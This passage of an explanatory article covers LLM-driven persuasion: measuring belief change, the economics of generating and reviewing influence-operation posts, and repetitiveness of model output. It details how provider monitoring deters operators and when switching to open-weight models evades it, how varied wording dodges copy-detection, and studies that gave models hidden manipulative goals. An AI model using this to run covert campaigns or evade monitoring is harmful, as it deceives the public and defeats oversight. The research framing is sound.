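# Automated persuasion with large language models: cost, control of the message, and effects on belief

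## What automated persuasion is and how its effects are measured

Automated persuasion is the use of software to write text intended to change what people think or do. The software is now usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It can draft a fundraising letter, a reply to a doubtful voter or a hundred social media posts within minutes. Political campaigns, charities and advertisers can publish such text under their own names. It can also be used in an influence operation, which is a coordinated effort to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. In both cases, the operator is the person or organisation that uses the model and decides where its output goes. The brief is the instructions and source material that tell the model what to argue, for whom and in what voice.

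In automated persuasion, a model writes a message from an operator's brief, then writes more versions for other readers or occasions. Someone has to check them for off-message output, meaning text that says something the operator did not want said or omits the intended point. The operator then has to deliver the messages, recipients have to read and believe them, and the belief has to last until it matters, such as on polling day. A failure at any step wastes the earlier work, so persuasion can be expensive even when writing the messages is cheap.

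### How a model turns a brief into text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as common words, parts of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The model is a neural network, a large mathematical function that can be adjusted. Developers train it on an enormous body of web pages, books and news articles, using a program that corrects the function when its predictions are wrong. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of training a leading model in 2022 at tens of millions of dollars or more. Operators don't pay this directly, because they rent or download a finished model and pay the inference cost, which is the price of running it to produce one output.

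To write text, a language model calculates the probability of each possible next token, and the software draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose, with invented figures, that after "Our library deserves" the model gives "your" a probability of 40%, "better" 25% and "a" 15%. One run might continue with "your support" and another with "better than closure", and each draw changes the probabilities for everything after it. With only three plausible tokens at each step, twenty steps allow about 3.5 billion sequences. An operator can therefore generate many different messages from one brief, although most would be close paraphrases of one another and the operator can turn the randomness down.

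The operator steers the model through the prompt, the text that the model receives before it writes. In chat systems, the prompt usually combines a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user normally does not see, with the user's own messages. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to give Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in both of their chat conditions. They instructed the model to use specific manipulative techniques in one condition, and not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation in the other.

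Post-training, the further training of a finished model, changes its behavior more deeply than a prompt does. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a model that follows instructions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used it to make models more persuasive, in experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. They trained some models further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. They also tried leaving the writing model unchanged and training a separate reward model to predict how far a reply would shift the reader's opinion. At each turn the writing model produced 12 or 20 candidate replies, and the software sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This method depends on random sampling to make the candidates differ. It added less to the persuasiveness of commercial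 models than of open ones, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this may be because commercial models' replies vary less.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

Political psychologists have long separated reaching people from convincing them. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, described the standard account as a process in two steps: a person receives a political message, then accepts or rejects it. The idea goes back to the psychologist William McGuire in the late 1960s. To receive a message, in the wording of the teaching summary *John Zaller's RAS Model*, is to be "exposed to and comprehend" it, so an email that someone opens and skims without following the argument does not count. The chance that a message changes a given person's mind is then the product of two chances:

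P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, once received)

The chance of receiving a message and the chance of accepting it can move in opposite directions. In Zaller's model, people who follow an issue closely receive more messages about it, but they also have the background knowledge to notice and resist messages that conflict with their existing leanings. The people easiest to convince often never read political messages. In Zaller's 1991 version, citizens also receive two opposing streams of messages. Most experiments on language models supply only one, which probably inflates the measured effect.

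Twenty years later, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) held that the core of his model was sound but that he had overrated the kind of opinion it explains, the positions people state in surveys. He cited the political scientist Gabriel Lenz, who found that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions and then give those positions little weight when they vote. A shift on a survey scale is evidence of persuasion, but it may not affect how people vote.

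Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, applied the two-step account to language models. They objected that almost all earlier research measured acceptance among people whom the researchers had already recruited to read or chat. Such survey experiments take exposure for granted, meaning that a message reaches a person who then reads it. Campaigns have to spend heavily on advertising, canvassing and phone calls to get noticed. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, goes further and calls persuasiveness the easy part, with attention much harder to get.

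### Persuasion and manipulation

Some writers use "persuasion" only for influence through reasons that the other person can inspect and reject. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines it more broadly, as any influence on belief or action that a person could in principle resist, and divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rationally persuasive output offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is a form of manipulation. The paper classifies threats as coercion rather than persuasion.

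El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. In their example, a fitness coach cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most accounts treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each has trouble with ordinary cases. For example, if manipulation must be hidden, then nagging and guilt trips do not qualify because people notice them, although most people would call them manipulative.

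A message can contain only true statements and still mislead through its choice of facts. Much of what operators commission carries this risk, because the brief fixes the conclusion before the model selects any evidence. Hiding the source is a separate issue. Goldstein and colleagues define influence operations by their covert or deceptive methods, whether or not the content is true, so an accurate, well-argued post from a fake local resident is still part of one. A signed campaign advertisement can manipulate readers without being covert.

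In nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, Akbulut and colleagues separately measured how often the model used manipulative techniques and how much participants' beliefs and behaviour changed. The frequency of the techniques did not reliably predict the size of the change. They call the change "persuasive efficacy", a deliberately neutral term, because a changed survey answer does not show whether good or bad reasons produced it. Nearly every effect size in this field has the same limitation.

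### Measuring a persuasion effect

A persuasion effect is the difference in attitude between people who got a message and a comparison group who did not. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues follow the usual design. Participants first rated their agreement with statements about one political issue on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned most of them to talk with a model instructed to argue for a set position, some to read a single message of about 200 words, and others to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone rated the same statements again.

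Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in every other respect, including those nobody measured. Without it, if a charity compared people who read its letter with people who did not, the results would mostly reflect existing differences between people who open such letters and people who don't. The comparison group accounts for changes in answers between one survey question and its repeat that are unrelated to the message. Chen and colleagues showed their comparison group a video on an unrelated subject, so that these participants also sat through something before answering again.

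In a hypothetical experiment, a charity wants to increase support for free school meals. It recruits 2,000 adults and randomly assigns half to read a generated message and half to read a neutral text about gardening.

| Invented example | Average support before | Average support after |
|---|---|---|
| Read the charity's message | 50 | 56 |
| Read about gardening | 50 | 52 |

The average score rose by 6 points among people who read the message and by 2 points in the gardening group, which read no argument, so the message's effect is 4 points. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 25 points, the effect is 4/25, or 0.16 standard deviations. In a sample with less disagreement, where the standard deviation is only 20 points, the same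 4-point effect would be 0.2 standard deviations.

Two random groups would differ somewhat by chance. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the difference is 25 × √(1/1000 + 1/1000), or about 1.1 points. An estimated effect of 4 points therefore has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.8 to 6.2. Researchers can narrow this interval by adjusting for each person's first answer, as Hackenburg and colleagues do. If first and second answers correlate at 0.8, the adjustment reduces the unexplained standard deviation from 25 points to 15 and narrows the interval to about 2.7 to 5.3.

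The 4 points are an average change, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Everyone may have moved slightly, or one person in ten may have moved by 40 points while the rest did not move. The figure also applies only to people who read the message. If the charity emails it to the public, 5% of recipients read it, and those readers respond as the participants did, the average effect across everyone on the list is 0.05 × 4, or 0.2 points. If the effect among readers has faded to 1.6 points a month later, the average across the list is 0.08 points.

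Studies report persuasion effects in several units, which causes confusion. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues averaged answers to three questions about immigration policy, each on a five-point scale, and found that a chatbot moved the average by 0.36 points, or about 9 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The share of people who supported one of the three policies, cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants, rose by about 13 percentage points. Researchers use "percentage points" for both kinds of result, even though one is a change in the average answer and the other is a change in the share of supporters. Simon compares a 10-point shift on the 0-to-100 scale to going from mild dislike of beer to lukewarm feelings about it. Relative figures can also mislead, since a message with an effect of 5 points is 25% more persuasive than one with an effect of 4 points, but the difference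 is only one point.

A measured effect depends on what the comparison group receives. Akbulut and colleagues gave their comparison group information cards that favoured one side, so their results show how much a conversation with the model adds to one-sided reading. If the charity had compared its message with an older leaflet that already moved people by 3 points, it would have found an effect of 1 point. That is how much more the message moves people than the leaflet does, but the message's total effect is 4 points.

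Most of the cheaper alternatives to measuring changes in attitude are poor substitutes. Some AI companies have asked raters how persuasive a message seems. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when it assessed its o1 model, since perceived persuasiveness rarely tracks measured changes in attitude. Goldstein and colleagues make a similar objection to clicks and shares, which are the data disinformation researchers typically have. A share shows that a post got attention, but it may not reflect a change in belief, because people share things they already believe.

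### What researchers forecast between 2021 and 2023

Worry about automated propaganda predates ChatGPT. In October 2021, OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology convened 30 specialists in disinformation and machine learning. The report by Goldstein and colleagues followed in January 2023 and contains three forecasts that later evidence can test. First, they expected text generation to make propaganda cheaper, which would draw in new actors, favour firms that sell propaganda for hire and make campaigns easier to enlarge. Second, they expected more varied text. Investigators often caught influence operations because fake accounts pasted the same words repeatedly, but a model could write each post afresh, in more convincing local language than a foreign propagandist might manage. Third, they expected chatbots that would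 argue with people one to one, in real time.

The evidence at the time was limited. In one field experiment that Goldstein and colleagues describe, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half of them written by OpenAI's GPT-3 and half by students. On some topics legislators answered the generated emails slightly less often, and on others the response rates were indistinguishable. That was good evidence that the text could pass as a constituent's, but the experiment measured replies, not changes in belief. The models of the day also lost coherence over long passages and could produce only about 1,500 words at a time. Goldstein and colleagues, citing the Georgetown center's 2021 report *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, judged them better at writing partisan tweets than at subtly slanting an existing news story.

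Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident that language models would be useful for influence operations but much less confident about how. They presented their scenarios as possibilities and noted that a campaign still needs the resources to get its content to its target. In 2023 they were uncertain whether tailoring an article to each kind of reader would be worth the effort, because that depended on how persuasive generated text was and how much more persuasive tailoring made it.

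## What it costs to write and check a message

For each generated message, an operator pays to run the model and pays anyone who checks the draft. At late-2026 prices, running the model for a short post costs from a few thousandths of a cent to about three cents. Paying someone to check the post usually costs more, even at very low wages.

### The price of generating text

Companies that rent out language models charge by the token. They set one price for input tokens, the text the model receives, and a higher one for output tokens, the text it produces. The bill for N messages is:

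cost = N × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The input includes the whole brief. In the simplest arrangement the operator sends the brief again, and pays for it again, with every message.

Suppose an operator wants 100,000 social media posts of 40 tokens each, or about 30 words. In autumn 2026, OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's frontier model (its most capable one on general sale), cost $8 and $40, according to the price list in *Flagship models*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page lists the same two prices for its own frontier model.

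| Cost of 100,000 posts | 100-token brief | 3,000-token brief | 3,000-token brief, cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $3 | $32 | $5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $240 | $2,560 | $280 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $240 | $2,560 | $220 |

The posts total 4 million tokens, which cost $2 on the cheap model and $160 on either frontier model. Sending a 3,000-token brief (about 2,200 words of background and style notes) 100,000 times uses 300 million tokens and costs fifteen times as much as the posts. All three models charge five times as much for output as for input, so the brief costs more than the post once it is more than five times as long.

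Caching removes most of that expense. The provider keeps a processed copy of the brief and charges between a tenth and a fortieth of the normal input price to reuse it, plus a small storage fee. Operators who can wait for results can also use batch processing, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists at half the standard rate. With both discounts, the long-brief job on GPT-6.2 Astra costs about $140.

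Other choices raise the cost. Many recent models work through a problem in reasoning tokens before answering, and the operator pays for these tokens at the output rate. OpenAI notes that a higher reasoning setting doesn't change the price per token but can change the number of tokens and the total cost. If a model generated 500 reasoning tokens for each 40-token post, the job would cost another $2,000 on GPT-6.2 Astra and $25 on GPT-6 Luna.

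Conversations cost more than single posts because the model has to process everything said so far before each reply. For example, a chatbot might have a 1,000-token brief and give eight 250-token replies to a voter who types 30 tokens at a time. Over the whole conversation, it would process about 16,000 input tokens and produce 2,000. Without caching, that costs 21 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra and about a quarter of a cent on GPT-6 Luna. Generating 20 candidates for each reply, as Hackenburg and colleagues sometimes did, would raise the cost of Astra's output alone from 8 cents to $1.60 per conversation.

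### Falling prices and open-weight models

The price of AI work of a given quality has fallen quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, its GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

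None of the five tests involves persuasive writing, so the price of that could fall at a different rate. The choice of test matters a good deal, since *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of annual falls that range from 3-fold on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. Roodman and Bye also find that the decline slows with time, from 75-fold a year when a level of performance is first reached to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Models could write a passable 30-word post several years ago, so the slower rate is probably the better guide for such posts.

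The price of the best available model has fallen much less. In June 2023 OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4, then its most powerful model, and GPT-6.2 Astra costs only a third less. An operator who always rents the leading model therefore gets better text for a similar price. Operators can save far more if 2023 quality is good enough for them, because GPT-6 Luna's output tokens cost 1/120 as much as GPT-4's did.

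Operators can avoid these fees by running an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published for anyone to download. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) had small models write political messages in the voices of assigned personas. The persona explained more of the models' behaviour than the choice of model did. *AI Propaganda Factories* (Olejnik, 2025), a shorter article on the same study, reports that the whole experiment ran on a powerful laptop without any paid service. Another language model scored the messages, and the study provides evidence that small models can keep to a persona but did not test whether readers found the messages convincing. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the most advanced models on general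 tests.

Running a model at home saves little money. A laptop that produces 30 tokens a second and draws 150 watts (both assumed figures) would take about 37 hours to write the 100,000 posts and use 5.6 kilowatt-hours. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $1.11. GPT-6 Luna produces the same output for $2, and does it far faster because a provider can handle many requests at once.

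The main attraction of open weights is control. No provider can see the operator's requests or close the account, and the operator can do further post-training on the model. This has become harder to do with hosted models, since OpenAI no longer accepts new users for its fine-tuning service, which let customers train its models on their own examples.

### What human review adds

Using a language model to write messages saves less money if human writers are also cheap. At a 2020 workshop on GPT-3, participants disagreed about whether automated disinformation would cost less than paying people to write it. Musser (2023) tried to settle the question in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* with a formula for the cost of each usable post. He designed the formula for influence operations, but it works for any operator who pays people to write or check short messages.

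A human-written post costs w/L, where w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts a person writes in an hour. Musser took both figures from job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll farms, offices where staff post political comments under false identities. Wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour. One farm, Cyber Front Z, expected 200 comments per shift in 2022, while the older Internet Research Agency had expected only five or six tweets an hour from some staff. Musser therefore let L vary from 5 to 25 and drew random combinations of wage and speed. The average cost per post was $0.44, with a possible range of $0.06 to $1.91.

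If nobody checks the drafts, the operator pays only the inference cost, IC. Musser put this at between $0.0006 and $0.024 per post, so unchecked automation was cheaper than human writing in every case. At his average figures, an operator who spends $1,000 setting up a model recovers it after about 2,330 posts. But he thought few campaigns in 2023 would post unchecked text, except those that aim only to distract people and care little about the quality of individual posts.

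He assumed most campaigns would use human review, in which a person reads and approves each message before it goes out. This adds two quantities to the calculation. The first, α, is how many times faster a person can obtain and review a draft than write a post from scratch. The second, p, is the usable-output rate, the share of drafts that the operator would send unchanged or after a light edit.

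A reviewer gets through αL drafts an hour, so each draft costs w/(αL) in wages, plus IC. It takes 1/p drafts on average to find a usable one. The machine route is therefore cheaper when:

(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, a human writer earns $5.47 an hour and produces 15 posts an hour, so each post costs 36.5 cents. (The random draws gave a higher average, 44 cents, because slow writers raise the cost per post by more than fast writers lower it.) Reviewing is six times as fast as writing (α = 6), so a reviewer on the same wage checks 90 drafts an hour, at 6.1 cents each. Inference adds about 1 cent, for a total of 7.1 cents per draft. If half the drafts are usable, each usable post takes two drafts and costs 14.2 cents, 61% less than a post written by a person.

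| Change to the midpoint case | Cost per usable post | Saving over a human writer |
|---|---|---|
| None (p = 0.5) | 14.2 cents | 61% |
| Inference is free | 12.2 cents | 67% |
| p rises to 0.75 | 9.4 cents | 74% |
| α rises to 10 | 9.3 cents | 75% |

Making inference free raises the saving by only 6 percentage points, because wages account for most of the cost. An operator saves more with a model that produces fewer unusable drafts, or with a quicker way to review drafts.

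With free inference, the saving simplifies to 1 − 1/(αp). For a perfect model, p is 1, so the saving is 1 − 1/α, or 83% when α is 6. An operator who reads every post can't save more than that without faster reviewers, even if inference prices fall 13-fold every year.

The imbalance is larger for a charity or campaign that pays ordinary wages. Suppose it pays reviewers $25 an hour, keeps the other midpoints and wants the 100,000 posts from the earlier example. If p is 0.5, reviewers have to read 200,000 drafts. That takes about 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person, and costs about $56,000. Generating the drafts with the short brief costs $6 on GPT-6 Luna or $480 on GPT-6.2 Astra. Even if the long brief is sent in full to the frontier model for every draft, generating them costs about $5,100, less than a tenth of the cost of review.

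Across all his random draws, Musser found that using a model broke even on average at a p of about 25%, with a 95% range from 12% to 51%. Most of that uncertainty came from α. Savings reached about 70% with a highly reliable model, slightly less than the midpoint figures suggest, because the draws include cases with slow reviewers. At a p of 75%, an operator would save about $3 million over a campaign of 10 million posts, with a 95% range from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

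Some campaigns have been that large. From data that Twitter released for parts of 2018 to 2021, Musser estimated that accounts linked to Serbia had posted about 17 million tweets, as had accounts linked to Saudi Arabia. But $3 million is a modest sum for a government. According to a count of public contracts that he cites, states paid private firms at least $60 million for influence operations between January 2019 and November 2020.

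### Monitoring by model providers

A company that rents out a model can monitor for misuse and close the accounts responsible. Musser accounted for this by giving each draft a probability λ of leading to detection, and each detection a penalty P. He assumed that a worker would need half an hour to two hours to open a new account and resume, which puts P at $6.84 on average. Monitoring therefore adds Pλ to the expected cost of every draft, including those the operator discards.

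At a detection rate of 0.1%, detection costs the operator an average of 0.7 cents a draft, which is small beside the cost of review. At 4%, it costs 27 cents. If p, the share of drafts that are usable, is 75% and the only alternative is human writers, Musser estimated that a provider would need to detect about 4% of drafts to make the operator give up on the model, with a 95% range from 0.9% to 12%. In a summary for Georgetown's CSET, he wrote that a 10% rate could wipe out the saving from using the model but would be extremely hard to achieve.

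Open-weight models weaken this deterrent because the operator has somewhere else to go. The operator will stay with the rented model only while:

Pλ < (w/(αL) + IC) × (p₁ − p₂)/p₂

Here p₁ is the share of the rented model's outputs that are usable, and p₂ is the same share for the open model. The right-hand side is the extra review that the worse model would require. If the two models are equally good, the right-hand side is zero, and any monitoring is a reason to switch. If the open model performs 90% as well as the rented one, and more than half of each model's outputs are usable, switching saves money once the provider detects about 0.2% of drafts. At that point, monitoring has added less than $250,000 to the cost of a 10-million-post campaign. Without an open alternative, monitoring could add as much as $3.5 million.

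Musser also considered operators who improve an open model themselves. He supposed that $600 of fine-tuning could raise the share of usable outputs (p) to 85%. The fine-tuned model would then be cheaper than an equally good rented model with a 0.1% detection rate for any campaign above roughly 130,000 posts. Training a flawless model from scratch for $4.6 million would pay off only after about 410 million posts. Even a government would struggle to justify that expense, particularly when someone else might release a better open model in the meantime.

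These results assume that operators look for the cheapest method, but some clearly settle for a convenient one. Musser notes that in 2023 networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal messages, which suggests that their operators were using a monitored chatbot and hardly checking its output. Olejnik expects serious covert operators to avoid rented models because the provider can detect them and expose the campaign. Monitoring may therefore catch mainly careless operators. Exposure is also a much heavier penalty than two hours of lost work, the largest in Musser's range, so monitoring may push covert operators towards open models more strongly than he estimates.

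### Outdated inputs and measured productivity

Musser's inference cost is the most obviously outdated input. He based it on 2023 prices and counted only the 40 output tokens, leaving out the brief. With a short brief, GPT-6 Luna now costs about 0.003 cents a post, a twentieth of the low end of his range. With a 3,000-token brief and no caching, GPT-6.2 Astra costs 2.6 cents, slightly above the high end. Using that figure in the midpoint case reduces the saving from 61% to 53%, and caching the brief raises it to 65%. Using a model still saves money when the inference price varies several hundredfold, because inference was already a minor part of the total cost.

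The value of α is more doubtful. Musser's range of 2 to 10 comes from studies of programmers who accepted or rejected suggested code. One study implied an α of 4.26, and another gave a minimum of 2.27. Those studies used early coding assistants, and checking a line of code is a different task from deciding whether a post suits a campaign. α may also vary with the length of the message. A fundraising letter takes much longer to write than to read, which should favour using a model, but it also gives the reviewer more statements to check.

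Musser cites two early studies that measured working time more directly. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang, college-educated professionals finished a range of tasks in 37% less time with a language model. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond estimated a 14% gain in efficiency among call-centre workers. Musser made little use of either study because neither reports how often people rejected the model's suggestions. But when inference is nearly free, the saving depends only on αp, the overall gain in speed, so the rejection rate isn't needed. The results correspond to an αp of about 1.6 and a 37% saving in labour for the professionals, and about 1.14 and 12% for the call-centre workers. Musser's midpoints with a p of 0.5 imply an αp of 3 and a saving of 67%.

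The measured gains are therefore well below those in Musser's central case. Neither study had people quickly approving 30-word posts, which is probably easier to speed up, and both tested models that are now more than three years old. Current models should produce more usable drafts. Even in 2023, Musser cited an experiment in which 16 of 18 propaganda articles written by GPT-3 (89%) made the intended argument, judged by a lenient standard.

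People still need to check better models' output on demanding work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report by Kelly Hong, who tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Writing a short post is far easier than most research work, so we can infer little from this result about p for a social media campaign. The result is more relevant to an operator who wants a model to research an issue, choose the arguments and write a long policy letter without supervision.

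The wage figures are also old and come almost entirely from Russia. This affects the dollar savings much more than the percentage savings, because a higher wage raises the cost of both writing and reviewing.

### Costs outside the calculation

Musser's formula covers only the cost of producing text. A covert operator also needs accounts that look genuine and survive the platform's attempts to remove them, and Musser says maintaining these accounts often costs more than the content. An open operator has to buy advertising, postage or access to a mailing list. If writing makes up 20% of a campaign's budget, a 67% saving on writing reduces the whole budget by only about 13%. The cost per persuaded voter depends on these expenses and on how many recipients read and believe the message.

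Some organisations may have little reason to pursue even that saving. Musser points out that a private firm selling propaganda for hire keeps whatever it saves, while a government department whose funding depends on its headcount could lose money by replacing writers. His formula also omits the benefit of better text, but a model that writes fluently in the local language may be worth paying for even when it saves nothing.

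The formula also counts only the reviewer's time as the cost of a bad draft, which is correct only if reviewers catch every one. For a charity that writes under its own name, a false claim or offensive remark that reaches donors can cost far more than the wages saved by not checking. At $25 an hour and 90 drafts an hour, review costs 28 cents a draft. If one draft in a thousand would do serious harm, and reviewers catch all of those, review pays for itself when each harmful message would cost the charity more than about $280. At Musser's midpoint wage of $5.47 an hour, the threshold is about $61.

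One bad letter could easily cost a charity more than $280 in donations and staff time, so the charity has good reason to keep paying reviewers or to look for cheaper checks that catch the same errors. An operator with thousands of disposable fake accounts may lose only one account over a bad message, so it will often be cheaper to post everything unread.

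## How varied the messages are, and whether tailoring them pays

An operator who can generate 100,000 posts for a few dollars still has to decide how much to vary them. Covert operators want varied wording because copied posts are easy to spot. Any operator may want different arguments for different readers, or several versions to test against each other.

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) found that testing advertisements can be very useful. It analyzed 146 experiments in which Democratic and other left-leaning American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. In the 2020 races below the presidency, the average advertisement raised the candidate's vote share among viewers by 1.2 percentage points, with a standard deviation between advertisements of 0.5 points. Features commonly thought to persuade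 voters, such as attacks on the opponent or new facts, predicted very little of this variation. Features associated with stronger effects in 2018 no longer were in 2020.

If effects follow a bell curve with those figures, the best of ten advertisements would move viewers by about 2.0 points on average, and the best of a hundred by about 2.5. If the hundred versions were close paraphrases whose effects varied by only 0.1 points, the best would achieve about 1.45, less than the best of ten that really differ. A language model reduces the cost of writing the versions but not the cost of testing them, which takes large samples. With 1,000 viewers for each advertisement, the standard error of the difference between two of them is about 2.2 points before any statistical adjustment, more than four times the spread in effects among advertisements that really differ.

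### Sources and measures of variety

Some of the variety in messages comes from random sampling, and the rest comes from changing the persona, audience or argument in the brief. For example, a campaign to save a library could combine five personas, four audiences and six arguments into 120 briefs. The messages would have a wide range of voices if the model kept to its personas, which it sometimes fails to do. Readers would still see only six arguments unless the model added its own.

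Variety of wording and variety of argument need different measures. Consider three sentences:

- Closing the library will hurt children who have nowhere quiet to study.
- Pupils without a desk at home lose out if the library shuts.
- Closing the library will hurt shops that depend on its visitors.

The simplest way to compare the wording of two texts is to count the word sequences they share. By that measure, the sentence about shops closely resembles the one about children, since both start with the same five words. The sentence about pupils shares only "the library" with either of them, but it makes the same argument as the one about children.

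To compare meaning, researchers use an embedding, a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. They treat each list as an arrow and calculate the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and unrelated texts score near 0. The score also rises when two texts share only a topic, length or tone, so all three library sentences would probably score fairly high against one another.

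A third approach is to label the main idea of each text and count the labels. If a share pᵢ of the texts uses idea i, the effective number of ideas is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). Three equally common ideas give 3. If 80% of the texts use one idea and two other ideas account for 10% each, the result is about 1.9, because most of the texts share the same idea.

### How far models repeat themselves

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of repetition, had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots, 50 times each. The average similarity among a model's 50 answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, whereas answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o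 both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". A sampling method intended to increase variety helped only a little, with 61% of pairs still scoring above 0.8.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected to comparing answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests. Two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they will always look more alike than answers to unrelated requests. From many of the original answers, they picked out pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains, but much less than the first comparison implied.

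Labelling the idea in each answer shows more clearly how varied the answers are. Jiang and colleagues had asked models for a metaphor involving time and described the answers as two clusters, one about a river and one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues found the river in 90% of those answers and weaving in about 3%, along with many rare alternatives. The river also appeared in about 80% of their own sample of 750 answers from 15 newer models. Among the answers that used a single metaphor, the effective number of ideas was 1.9. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

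They also tested whether a different prompt would help. All five rewordings, such as asking for originality, raised diversity as measured by embeddings. Under the strongest ones, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be chance. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports a similar result for brainstorming, where more specific briefs made individual ideas more novel but the models' ideas as a whole stayed similar to each other.

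Neither study of the "hivemind" compares the models with people, who also compare time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid volunteers but dropped it because they suspected that most of the answers came from language models. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a human comparison for essays, an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay, despite attempts to vary the prompts and settings. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) covers 23 models in 13 languages and shows that the repetition is not limited to English. Individual models also repeated themselves when repetition was measured by wording instead of embeddings.

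### Why models converge

One likely cause is the post-training in which developers adjust the model towards the answers people prefer when shown pairs. A common version rewards answers that raters like and penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. At the optimum, the probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the weight of the penalty.

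Suppose, with invented figures, that a model uses argument A in 40% of its messages and arguments B and C in 30% each. Raters prefer A in 55% of comparisons with either of the others, which corresponds to a score advantage of 0.2. Training with β at 0.1 raises A's share to 83%, and training with β at 0.05 raises it to 97%. A slight preference among raters can therefore make the output nearly uniform, and raters who like B best will seldom see it.

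*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of research on the diversity of model output, cites an experiment in which essays that people wrote with the help of a preference-trained model varied less in meaning than essays written with one without that training. But preference training can't easily explain why models from rival companies choose the same phrases. The causes are still unsettled, though Jiang and colleagues suggest that the companies may share sources of training data, or that models may learn from text other models wrote.

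Most of this research concerns metaphors, essays and product copy. The evidence on political text is thinner, but it also suggests that models produce similar messages. LaChapelle and Tucker (2023), in *Generative AI in Political Advertising*, gave several chatbots the same request for a campaign advertisement and got very similar results, full of stock slogans. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had GPT-4 write a new message for every participant, either generic or tailored to the participant's background and views. Embeddings of the full generic and tailored messages formed separate clusters. When the researchers had a model reduce each message to one sentence stating its core argument, the clusters largely overlapped, so tailoring had changed the presentation far more than the argument.

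An operator who wants a wide range of arguments will probably have to supply them in the brief. Varied wording makes it harder to find a covert campaign by searching for copied text, but it does little to help test which argument works best.

### When tailoring can help

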